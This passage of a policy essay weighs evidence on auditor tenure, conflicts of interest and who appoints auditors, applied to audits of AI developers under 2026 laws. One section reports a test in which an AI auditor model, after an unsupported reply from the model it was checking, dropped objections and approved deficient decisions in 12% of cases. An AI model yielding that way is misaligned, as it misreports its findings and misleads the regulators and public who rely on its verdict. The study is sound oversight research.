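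Myers, Myers and Omer (2003), whose work Singer and Zhang place with this majority, studied accruals, which are amounts a company records before cash changes hands, such as a sale the customer has not yet paid for. Managers can inflate profits by recording accruals too optimistically. Researchers use a statistical model to estimate how large a company's accruals should be, and treat the unexplained remainder as a sign of possible manipulation. The remainders were less extreme at companies that had kept the same auditor for longer, which is consistent with experienced auditors restraining their clients' boldest choices.

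Some studies found problems in long audit relationships as well. Davis, Soo and Trompeter (2009) examined whether companies used accruals to meet analysts' profit forecasts. According to Singer and Zhang, they found signs of weaker audits in both the early and late years of the relationship, but only before the American reforms of 2002.

Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit partner tenure and audit quality*, studied individual partners instead of firms. Their Australian data identify the partner in charge of each audit and come from a period when no rule limited how long a partner could stay. Partners with long tenure were less likely to warn that a struggling company might not survive. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002), which Singer and Zhang also review, found almost the reverse for firms, which were less likely to give this warning before a bankruptcy when they were new to the client. Both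 results can be true, because a firm builds up files and expertise that help it judge the client, while the partner in charge may grow close to the client's managers.

Researchers can rarely observe an audit directly. Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015), in *Audit firm tenure, non-audit services and internal assessments of audit quality*, obtained the ratings that one of the four largest accounting firms gave 265 of its own American audits after internal reviews. First-year audits were the most likely to get a low rating, even though they took more hours than later ones. They also earned a discounted fee, so an auditor that bids low to win a client may be short of money in the year when it has the most to learn.

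How audits changed after the first year depended on whether the client was a public or private company. The University of Kentucky's *Have you kept your auditor too long*, a summary of the study, reports that audits of public companies improved slowly and were not significantly better than first-year audits until the relationship had lasted more than 13 years. Audits of private companies improved quickly after the first year, but after a very long relationship they fell back to about where they had started. The researchers attribute the difference to regulators and investors, who kept the auditors of public companies disciplined. AI auditors under the Illinois act would face some of the same pressure because the developer must publish the report, but readers will see a redacted version and may have little to compare it with.

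### How long errors survive

Singer and Zhang used a measure closer to the auditor's job. They collected 3,465 accounting errors from 2000 to 2013 that American-registered companies later corrected, and counted how many annual reports in a row each error had affected. An error that appeared in a quarterly report but not in the annual one counted as zero, because the auditor had stopped it in time. They compared this count with how long the auditor had been in place when the error began.

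When the auditor had served for three years or less, errors lasted about 9% less time than when it had served for four to ten. With an auditor of eleven years or more, they lasted about 6% longer. Within the first ten years, each extra year of tenure lengthened errors by about 2%, or roughly 20% between the first year and the tenth. After that, the researchers found no further change. These differences are small in practice, since the average error affected 1.2 annual reports and 9% of that is about a tenth of one report.

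Singer and Zhang ran a second test using the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to find new auditors. They matched former Andersen clients whose errors had begun in 2000 or 2001 with companies whose errors began at the same time but who kept their auditors. The errors at the former Andersen clients ended sooner. This is good evidence that a new auditor can find what the previous one overlooked, though not every new auditor would search as hard as one that had just taken over a client from a disgraced firm.

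These results concern a different question from the earlier ones, which they seem to contradict. A new auditor may be worse at preventing errors in its first years and still be quicker to notice those that occur. If experienced auditors prevent the simple errors, the ones left at their clients will last longer because they are harder to spot. On the other hand, the sample contains only errors that somebody eventually found, so it would omit any that never came to light because the auditor was too close to its client. Singer and Zhang also did not distinguish errors found by the auditor from those found by the company or a regulator.

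### Why the averages mislead

The accruals used in many of these studies are a weak measure of an auditor's work. An unusual accrual may come from manipulation, a real change in the business or an error in the model that predicted a different figure. Accruals also depend as much on the managers as on the auditor, who may have had nothing to correct. In Carey and Simnett's data, long-serving partners gave fewer warnings, but their clients' accruals looked normal, so a researcher who looked only at accruals would have missed the difference.

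Counts of corrected accounts are also hard to interpret, because a correction appears only if somebody makes an error and somebody finds it. If companies with long-serving auditors correct their accounts less often, those auditors may be preventing errors or overlooking them. Or error-prone companies may change auditors more often.

This last possibility affects nearly all the research. Suppose 100 well-run companies keep the same auditor for ten years, while 100 badly run ones change every two years. Each year, 5% of the well-run companies and 20% of the badly run ones publish a serious error, whoever audits them. In a typical year, 20 well-run companies and all 100 badly run ones are in their first two years with an auditor, and 21 of these 120 publish an error (17.5%). Of the other 80 companies, all well run, four publish one (5%). New auditors appear to be more than three times as bad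 as long-serving ones, although no auditor in the example got better or worse.

Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, showed that real data have this flaw. Audit relationships that lasted differed from short-lived ones at the outset, before the auditor had time to learn about the client or befriend its staff. When the researchers compared each client-auditor pair with its own earlier years instead of with other pairs, they found no evidence that audit quality changed with tenure. They concluded that the earlier link between tenure and quality was probably a result of selection.

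Cheynel and Zhou (2024), in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, viewed long relationships more favorably. They estimated a model of competition between audit firms in which longer tenure makes an audit cheaper to produce and raises its quality, so clients are less likely to misstate their accounts. Their result depends on how well the model describes why clients stay. The comparison by Zhou, Weber and Wen needs fewer such assumptions and deserves more weight on the narrow question of whether quality changes within a relationship.

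A flat average does not prove that auditors stay independent, however, because they may get better at finding problems while becoming less willing to report them. Zhou and colleagues' measures, like earlier ones, capture only the combined result, not the separate chances that an auditor finds a problem and then reports it. Their work is still strong evidence against a steep general decline, at least among accountants, whose work regulators and courts examine.

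### Inspectors who return to the same site

Inspections of restaurants and factories give clearer evidence, because inspectors record each violation and researchers can compare different inspectors at the same site. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Ginger Zhe Jin and Jungmin Lee studied restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010. An inspector new to a restaurant reported about 13% to 18% more violations than one making a second visit. This was partly because some inspectors were stricter than others, and partly because new inspectors noticed violations that returning ones overlooked.

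An earlier paper by the same pair, *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (Jin and Lee, 2013), suggests that inattention explains much of what inspectors miss. It found that Florida's inspectors detected 11% more violations after the state gave them a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 possible ones. The device made inspectors look at things they had been passing over, without changing their loyalties. An audit firm would want the same from a checklist for a team in its sixth year with a developer.

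Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009, mostly for brands checking on their suppliers. Audit teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5. The company assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably did not deliberately send returning auditors to better factories.

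The number of violations also fell with each audit, whoever did it. A factory's second audit found about 0.9 fewer violations than its first, and its fourth found 2.8 fewer than its first. The researchers separated this decline from the effect of a returning auditor, which was only 0.3 fewer violations. Most of the decline may be real improvement, although a factory can also learn what auditors look for. Someone who saw only the falling totals couldn't tell how much each contributed, and could easily blame the auditor's familiarity with the factory for a decline that had little to do with it.

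General auditing experience had the opposite effect from experience at one factory. Teams whose most senior member had worked longer for the auditing company reported more violations, though each extra year added less, and teams with more training also reported more. The findings of Short and colleagues therefore give some reason to prefer auditors who have worked with many clients but have not audited the same one repeatedly. Short and Toffel's summary of a decade of such research for Harvard Business School lists surprise visits and auditors new to the factory among the features of the most accurate audits. Surprise visits will be difficult for an AI auditor to arrange because the developer has to prepare access, and a supply of auditors new to each developer will be hard to sustain when so few developers exist.

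A count of violations cannot show whether a site was safe. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) tested whether the results of Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections at American medical device plants predicted later product recalls. Ball said in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that the team used recalls because they are hard to manipulate, whereas a plant with fewer violations may simply have improved.

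The sample covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years. A bad inspection was a good predictor of future recalls when an investigator visited a plant for the first time, but not on later visits by the same investigator. *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), an announcement from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, adds that the risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit and 57% higher after a third. Siemsen suggested that familiarity might allow the plant to relax its standards. The researchers estimated that rotating investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year and would cost the FDA $800,000 in extra travel.

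The 57% figure should be read with some caution. Ball and colleagues' appendix lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, but only 171 third visits. The FDA might also have sent an investigator back to a plant because the plant had problems, which would raise the risk of a recall even if the inspections stayed just as rigorous. The more basic finding, that a repeat visitor's results lose their predictive value, is harder to explain away. This finding is also striking because FDA investigators are civil servants. The plants don't pay them and can't replace them with somebody more lenient, so rules about fees would not have helped.

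### How judgement shifts without intent

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the slow version of this process moral seduction. They theorize that professionals often don't realize how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. For example, an auditor accepts a doubtful explanation one year because it seems reasonable, and by the next year it is part of how the auditor understands the company.

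Auditors with a conflict of interest may believe their biased judgements rather than knowingly misreport the truth. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this by asking participants with ties to one interested side for both private judgements and public statements. Participants' judgements moved towards that side even in private, when they had clear incentives to be objective. Because the private and public answers agreed, the researchers concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments.

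Working auditors show the same tendency. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe an experiment with 139 auditors from one of the largest accounting firms. Each judged five ambiguous cases. Half imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and half imagined that they had been hired by another company that did business with it. Those who imagined being hired by the audited company were about 30% more likely to conclude that its accounts followed the rules, even though they had never met the client and would never earn anything from it.

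These experiments show that such a bias can be present from the first day, before any friendship has formed, and that ambiguity strengthens it. They lasted only an afternoon, so they cannot show how quickly it grows over ten years. The bias weakens the deterrents in the previous section's calculation, which assumed that an auditor knows it is leaving something out. A large fine may stop an auditor from hiding a finding, but it has little effect on one that sincerely believes there is nothing to find. Whether a safeguard is adequate is ambiguous enough that a sincere auditor's answer can gradually move far from an impartial one.

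AI models can also become more lenient when they act as auditors. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a 2026 test with 150 borderline cases, some about what a developer should disclose in a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and limits. One AI model defended a decision with some evidence, but not enough to satisfy a written policy. A second model, the auditor, gave a private verdict. In most versions, the first model could then reply before the auditor gave its final verdict.

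After receiving a reply that contained no new evidence, the auditor dropped its objection and approved the decision in 12% of cases, usually by turning the objection into a caveat. It wrongly approved none of the 25 cases without a reply. A reminder to stay independent and rely on evidence cut the failure rate after a reply from 12% to 4%, and the remaining failures were all in the model-card cases, where the policy left the most room for interpretation. The comparison group is small. Even if the true failure rate without a reply were also 12%, a sample of 25 cases would contain no failures about 4% of the time.

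These AI auditors had no fees to lose and no history with the company, so the test isolates the effect of hearing the company's account. Human auditors of AI developers will hear the developer's account constantly, since they need staff to explain the systems. The blog's author proposes that an auditor that has objected to missing evidence should change its verdict only if it gets that evidence or openly states why it no longer requires it. A human team could follow the same rule and would then have a record of when and why it gave way. But the author admits that the rule is very strict, because a good argument without new evidence can be a legitimate reason to change one's mind.

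### A forecast for AI audits

The first audit of an AI developer will probably miss more than any later one, because the auditor will not yet know which teams run which tests, where the company records a decision to release a model, or whom to ask when a document is missing. The best support for this from accounting is Bell, Causholli and Knechel's internal ratings, which assess the auditor's work directly and so depend less on which companies change auditors. Illinois adds to the problem by starting audits of every covered developer in 2028. Almost all of that year's reports will come from auditors new to the company, unless developers keep the auditors they hire under the White House accord or use ones that have already evaluated their models.

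How long the improvement lasts depends on how fast the developer changes. The following example uses invented numbers. An auditor's chance of finding a serious problem rises from 40% if it knows nothing about the developer to 80% if it knows everything. In each audit it learns half of what it did not know, which helps it from the next audit on. It reports 90% of what it finds in the first year, and this share shrinks by 3% a year as the auditor grows closer to the developer. In the second column of results, the developer replaces half of its systems between audits, so the auditor loses half of what it knew. The last column also assumes that the auditor grows closer to the developer more slowly because of these changes, so the share it reports shrinks by only 1% a year.

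| Audit | Stable systems | Half of systems replaced each year | Half replaced, and familiarity grows more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The figures show the chance that an audit reports a serious problem. When systems are stable, audits improve until the fifth year and then decline slowly, though the tenth is still much better than the first. When systems change rapidly, the auditor has gained nearly all it can by the third audit, and familiarity has cancelled that gain by the tenth. If the developer has one serious problem a year, about four of the ten go unreported when systems are stable and about six when they change rapidly.

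The reasons for missing problems also change. In the first audit, the auditor fails to find 60% of problems, and finds another 4% but leaves them out. From the eighth audit on, an auditor of stable systems is more likely to find a problem and leave it out than to fail to find it. If the systems change rapidly, failing to find problems is still the larger cause in the tenth audit, because the auditor never catches up.

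These conclusions depend on how fast familiarity grows, which nobody has measured for AI auditors. If the reporting share shrank by 10% a year instead of 3%, audits would fall below their first-year quality by the eighth year if systems were stable, and by the fourth if they changed rapidly. Accounting firms do not seem to decline that steeply, since Zhou and colleagues would probably have seen it. But the accountants in those studies had detailed rules to follow and many clients to fall back on, and AI auditors have fewer of both.

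The most likely turning point for an AI audit firm is between its third and fifth annual audit of the same developer. For individual auditors it could come sooner, since returning inspectors in Florida and at the FDA already seemed to do worse on their second visit. The number of visits may also matter more than the number of years, in which case an IVO that reports every six months would reach the turning point earlier. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo, which have already worked with the big developers, would begin their first formal audit with some of an incumbent's knowledge and familiarity. A regulator that counts tenure from the first signed audit would miss those earlier years.

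Rapid change in AI makes an auditor's technical knowledge outdated faster than it reduces the auditor's familiarity with the developer. It helps independence in one way, because the auditor does not have to defend last year's opinion of a model that the developer has since retired. But it also makes the auditor depend more on the developer's staff to explain what is new, and they may be the same people as last year. Their managers, the company's safety framework and its procedure for approving a release tend to outlast any model. An auditor in its sixth year is therefore most likely to be lenient about these lasting arrangements, such as a release committee that always meets after the decision has effectively been made. The problems it fails to notice are more likely to be in the newest systems, where six years of experience with the company may help little more than one.

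## Deciding who appoints and pays the auditor

An auditor grows familiar with a developer no matter who hires it, but its fear of losing the client depends on who decides whether to rehire it next year. In the earlier condition for leaving out a finding, p represents this fear as the amount by which an adverse report raises the auditor's chance of losing the client. If whoever appointed the auditor did not care what the report contained, p would be zero, and the auditor would gain nothing by leaving out a finding, however much it expected to earn from the client later.

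### Five ways to appoint and pay an auditor

The table starts with the arrangement closest to the developer and ends with the most distant.

| Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Main remaining weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's management | Developer | Managers can replace an auditor that criticises them | Most AI evaluations so far |
| An independent committee of the developer's board | Developer | The committee may share the company's interest in a good report | Listed companies in the United States |
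| The developer, from a licensed list | Developer | The developer can pick the most lenient firm on the list | FRONTIER Act, for very large developers |
| A regulator | Developer | Without a rival bid, fees can rise | South Korea, for three years in every nine |
| A regulator | A common fund | The developer still controls access | Gujarat's pollution audits, in an experiment |

In 2002, after Enron, American law made board committees responsible for hiring the auditor. This suits accounting because false accounts harm shareholders, whom the board represents. But most people an unsafe AI model could hurt own no shares in its developer. A committee that serves shareholders faithfully might still prefer an auditor that doesn't delay a profitable release. A committee with a legal duty to the public would have less reason to prefer one.

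A list of licensed auditors keeps out incompetent ones, but p stays the same if the developer can switch to another firm on the list whenever it dislikes a report. Having different parties choose and pay the auditor also achieves little by itself. If a common fund paid whichever auditor the developer chose, the auditor would still need the developer's goodwill to be chosen again. If a regulator chose the auditor but the developer negotiated the fee, the developer could pay for too few hours to find anything.

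### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when the audited company no longer appoints or pays its auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment the researchers ran there with the state's pollution regulator.

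Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler exhaust, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, the regulator could strike off auditors that filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

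The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 of them in the old system and put 233, chosen at random, into a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
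- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings. These "back-checks" were unannounced and usually took place within two weeks or so.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

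Near the end of the study, the researchers ran back-checks at plants in the old system, where auditors did not expect them. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that spares a plant a penalty without making it look suspiciously clean, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range.

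Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. At plants in the new system, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

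Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so only those plants had much to fear from an honest report. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction because a few extremely dirty plants in the old system contribute to it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

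Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately, but they have some weaker evidence on the individual changes. Reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, though something else may have changed between the two years. Higher pay did not make audit firms honest in general, since firms that received it continued to file false reports on plants in the old system.

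The experiment therefore cannot show what random assignment would achieve without back-checks. The researchers argue that back-checks do little if plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still wins business. Without back-checks, they argue, assigning auditors and paying them well also does little, because a plant can bribe its auditor. The experiment lasted only two years, so it provides no evidence on whether auditors would still have been honest by a tenth audit.

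Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, plants now pay a fixed price, and software makes the draw so that neither auditors nor officials can influence it. This protects against the risk that an auditor appointed by a regulator will start trying to please the regulator instead of the company. A government that wants its AI industry to grow quickly, or that uses a developer's models itself, may also prefer a mild report.

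### South Korea's designated auditors

In South Korea, a company chooses its own auditor for six years, and the financial authorities then choose one for the next three. The rule covers listed companies and large unlisted ones whose owners also manage them. The law took effect in November 2018, after a 5.7 trillion won fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering came to light in 2015. The Asia Business Daily reports that the company's auditor had overlooked the fraud.

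Companies soon complained about the cost. The average audit fee for a listed company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment*. Designation cannot explain all of this increase, because it was one of three big accounting reforms. But the same newspaper's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that hourly fees and audit hours both rose after the system began. A designated auditor faces no rival bid, so a regulator that assigns AI auditors would have to set the fee too, as the Gujarat researchers did.

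Studies disagree about whether audits improve when a regulator chooses the auditor. Korea previously did this only for companies with strong reasons to manipulate their accounts. Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, found that those companies had lower unexplained accruals than companies that chose their own auditors. Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, found no improvement in accruals, audit hours, auditors' reservations about the accounts, or companies' tendency to narrowly meet profit targets. Neither study could compare similar companies, because regulators picked the ones they already suspected.

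The present system is easier to study because a company's turn to have its auditor designated depends mainly on the calendar. Kim and Kim's *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* links designation to better accounts, measured by how much managers smooth profits between years. Tae-Hyoung Mun found no significant effect on accruals in 2019 and 2020. Mun had to work out which companies had designated auditors because the government does not publish a list, and any mistakes would have made an effect harder to detect.

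Even a clear improvement would be hard to interpret, because a designated auditor is also a new one. It might do better because the company did not choose it or because it has no past conclusions to defend. An earlier Korean rule forced companies to change firms but let them pick the replacement, so those auditors were new but still chosen by the company. Designation might also have an effect before the new auditor arrives, if companies and their outgoing auditors correct doubtful entries that the new auditor could find. In that case, a similar rule could make an AI developer's chosen auditor stricter in its last years, when familiarity would otherwise make it more lenient.

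Korea has since loosened the rule. By 2021, more than half of listed companies had designated auditors, and The Asia Business Daily reported complaints that these auditors made excessive demands. Accounting firms themselves suggested extending free choice to nine years or cutting designation to two. Under rules that took effect in May 2025, a company with excellent accounting and audit governance can postpone designation for three years, which gives it nine years of free choice. The first three companies qualified that September, according to *KT&G, KB Financial Group, and Hyundai Motor Securities Granted Three-Year Deferral*. The tobacco company KT&G had 23 staff supporting its audit committee, and the committee at KB Financial Group dealt with the auditor without managers present.

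Korea therefore now temporarily accepts a strong board committee's choice of auditor in place of the regulator's. It is too early to know whether these companies' audits will suffer, and the government plans to review the whole system in 2028. An AI regulator could copy the exception, but only if it could tell whether a committee controls the auditor's appointment or just approves what managers propose.

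### Credit ratings that the issuer pays for

Credit rating agencies are the best-known example of the opposite arrangement. A company that wants to borrow by selling bonds usually chooses and pays the agency that rates how safe the bonds are. Investors rely on the rating, and regulators in many countries give it an official role.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how a rating agency's business interests affect its ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the issuer and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Different methods could explain a constant gap, but not easily one that grows with the money involved. Griffin and Tang studied ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. Inside one agency, the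 team that dealt with customers was less accurate than the team that monitored existing ratings, even though the agency had the knowledge to do better. The difference between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

Fracassi, Petry and Tate (2016), in *Does Rating Analyst Subjectivity Affect Corporate Debt Pricing?*, compared the credit ratings that different agencies gave the same company at the same time. They found that analysts became more optimistic and less accurate the longer they had covered a company. The study followed individual analysts, so it does not show that replacing the whole agency would help.

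In 2008, an agreement between New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies required issuers to pay the agencies upfront. Paying upfront makes it harder for an issuer to withhold a fee over a bad rating, but the issuer can still hire a different agency for its next rating. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on an audit's result has the same limitation.

### What the 2026 laws and bill provide

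| Measure | Who chooses and pays | Rules on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | The developer, every year | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; the fee may not depend on the result; the report must address conflicts of interest |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it hires a designated IVO at all | Criteria for designation due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No rule on appointment | No interest or relationship likely to impair independence; no seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit |
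| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer | The auditor must show competence but needs no licence |
| FRONTIER Act, six-monthly assessment | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The Commerce Department sets standards of independence and can withdraw a licence |

All of these measures leave the choice of auditor to the developer. Their independence rules mostly cover ties other than the audit itself, such as shares, jobs and side business, so the auditor can still profit from being hired again next year. The rules are useful anyway, because a consulting contract or a large shareholding could easily be worth more than that profit.

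AB 1405's employment restrictions on auditors became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. Earlier versions would have barred an auditor from working for a client within 12 months of finishing an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. The summary of the final law that CalMatters reproduces includes only the ban on seeking or taking a job during the audit and the general rule on relationships. An auditor could apply for a job with the developer as soon as it finished its report, unless the state treats this as a breach of the general rule. The law also lets the public report misconduct by registered auditors, which may help expose such cases.

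The measures also differ in who sees the report first. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the developer in Illinois receives the report and then sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. This would leave the auditor less exposed to pressure, because the developer could not ask for a softer version before the government received the original.

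AI developers could be required to announce a change of auditor and disclose recent disagreements with the old one, as listed companies in the United States must. This small change would not affect who appoints the auditor, but it would let a regulator ask why a developer had replaced its auditor after a critical report. Developers would then be less likely to dismiss an auditor for such a report.

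### The case for competing verifiers

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act see letting developers choose their auditors as an advantage. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Under that proposal, governments set the objectives, and licensed private regulators compete over how to meet them. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, has argued for a version he compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

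The argument for private verifiers is that officials understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and a test written into law could be out of date within a year. Private verifiers can hire specialists and revise their methods quickly. Competition should reward those that find better methods, and the government can remove those that do poor work. Fathom says the bill holds developers and verifiers to one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, without fixing a testing method in law.

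The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would select and pay the verifiers that certify them. Verifiers would then compete to please developers, who may value an easy pass more than a better test. The institute would instead use compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers lose their own money if they misjudge a risk.

Supporters reply, first, that reputation will discipline verifiers. King argues that no developer wants to work with a verifier known to be slow or incompetent. That may be true, but a developer can still prefer a verifier that is fast, competent and lenient. Reputation protects the public only if the people judging the verifier want it to be strict. Investors and large business customers might, if they could tell strict verifiers from lenient ones.

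The other reply is that the government can withdraw a licence. In Gujarat, the regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors when auditors were falsely reporting 29% of readings as within the limit. Its review of their reports was mostly a formality, so the threat did little to deter them until someone started repeating the measurements. A licence could work better in AI, where there would be far fewer reports to read, but the government would still need someone with the skill and access to find what a verifier had missed.

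Developers also gain more from finding a lenient verifier when a certificate is worth more. Connecticut enacted a pilot in spring 2026 under which the state may approve up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company defend itself in court. An earlier design for SB 813 would have gone further by shielding developers from liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the attorney general. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed third-party assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

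Verifiers can compete even if developers don't choose them. They could compete for licences and develop their own methods while a regulator assigned them to developers and gave more work to those whose findings held up when someone else repeated the assessment. More auditors volunteered for the Gujarat experiment than it needed, which suggests that good auditors will accept assignment if the pay covers the cost of honest work.

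In a market this small, a purely random draw could leave an auditor with no clients for a year, which a specialist firm might not survive. With five developers and three equally likely auditors, each auditor would have a 13% chance of this in a given year. The Gujarat researchers avoided this problem by allocating plants in proportion to each firm's capacity. A yearly draw would also be expensive. In the earlier example, each change of auditor adds $1.5m in start-up and switching costs. With three auditors in the draw, a developer would change auditor two years in three on average, at an average cost of $1.0m a year. Drawing once every three years would reduce this to about $0.33m a year.

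### Where the money could come from

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the developer. Insurers could pay for audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. A regulator could run a common fund. Businesses that use AI in regulated or high-stakes work could pay. An industry body or independent organization could collect a levy from all developers. These methods could also be combined. They give particular attention to payment by insurers or regulators but recommend no single model, because so little evidence exists on how the alternatives work.

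A levy could be small. If six developers each had $5 billion in revenue, a 0.1% charge would raise $30 million a year. At the $2 million per audit assumed earlier, auditing all six each year would cost $12 million, leaving $18 million for start-up costs, repeat checks and training new auditors. Deciding who controls the money is harder. If an industry body ran the fund, developers could jointly cut funding for a strict auditor that none of them could dismiss alone.

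A fund also has to decide what to reward. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how paying auditors for each violation they find could fail to make them look harder. In the model, a good auditor spends one unit more than a bad one and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while a bad auditor catches none. Companies can see which kind they have before they decide how carefully to work.

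Suppose companies behave safely under a good auditor and cut corners under a bad one, and the government pays auditors a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company they catch. A good auditor has nobody to catch, so it earns no bounty and loses the one unit it invested. A bad auditor also catches nobody, but it has invested nothing. Auditors therefore learn to stop investing, and companies go back to cutting corners.

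The model's alternative is to pay every auditor the 1.2 units and take the money back if the government later discovers unsafe behaviour that the auditor missed. The good auditor now gains 0.2 units and the bad one ends with nothing, so auditors profit from investing in better methods. Gujarat's accuracy bonus similarly rewarded readings that matched the back-checks rather than readings that showed violations. Auditors therefore had no reason to exaggerate pollution, as they might if they were paid a bounty for each violation.

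The model is only a rough guide to AI audits. It assumes 50 developers. The benefit shrinks when about ten dominate the market, which is still more than the six that signed the White House accord. The model also assumes that auditors may be careless but never hide what they find. Finally, it requires a government that can discover what auditors missed. Otherwise, officials would never take the money back from auditors, whatever the quality of their work.

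### What appointment cannot change

If a regulator appoints and pays the auditor, the developer can no longer threaten to dismiss it, but the developer still controls the auditor's access to information. It might even be less helpful to an auditor it did not choose. It could leave the auditor with less to report by sending documents late, allowing interviews only with a lawyer present, or interpreting "reasonably necessary" access narrowly when the auditor asks for internal test results.

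Gujarat's plants had a little of this power, because auditors arranged their visits in advance and a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. But the back-checkers came without warning and could measure the plant's pollution themselves. An AI auditor cannot independently measure most of what it needs to know, such as how a model behaves inside the company before release, or whether managers overruled a safety team. If a regulator sent a second auditor to check the first, that auditor would have to ask the same developer for the same access.

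An independently appointed auditor needs a right of access that someone else enforces. King describes IVOs under the FRONTIER Act as having visibility into a developer's full operations and records. An auditor that had to complain to the developer about a refusal would still be bargaining with it. If the auditor reported every refused or delayed request to the body that appointed it, that body could demand the material or make the refusal public. The auditor would then not have to hold back complaints to keep the developer's goodwill.

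The developer can also still offer jobs to the auditor's staff, whoever appoints their firm.

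## Deciding how long an auditor may stay

In other fields, lawmakers try to stop auditors and clients from growing too close by limiting how long an auditor may stay and how soon its staff may take a job with the client. But an auditor that has to leave takes years of knowledge about the client with it.

### Four rules and their aims

| Rule | What it requires | What it is meant to change |
|---|---|---|
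| Firm rotation | The client must replace its audit firm after a set number of years | The firm's hope of more work, its habits, and its reluctance to contradict its own earlier reports |
| Partner rotation | The firm must replace the person who leads the audit | That person's closeness to the client's managers |
| Compulsory re-tendering | The client must invite rival bids after a set number of years, but may choose the same firm again | The fee, and the firm's confidence that it will stay |
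| Cooling-off period | Auditors must wait before joining a client, and a client's former staff must wait before auditing it | The hope of a job, and loyalty to former colleagues |

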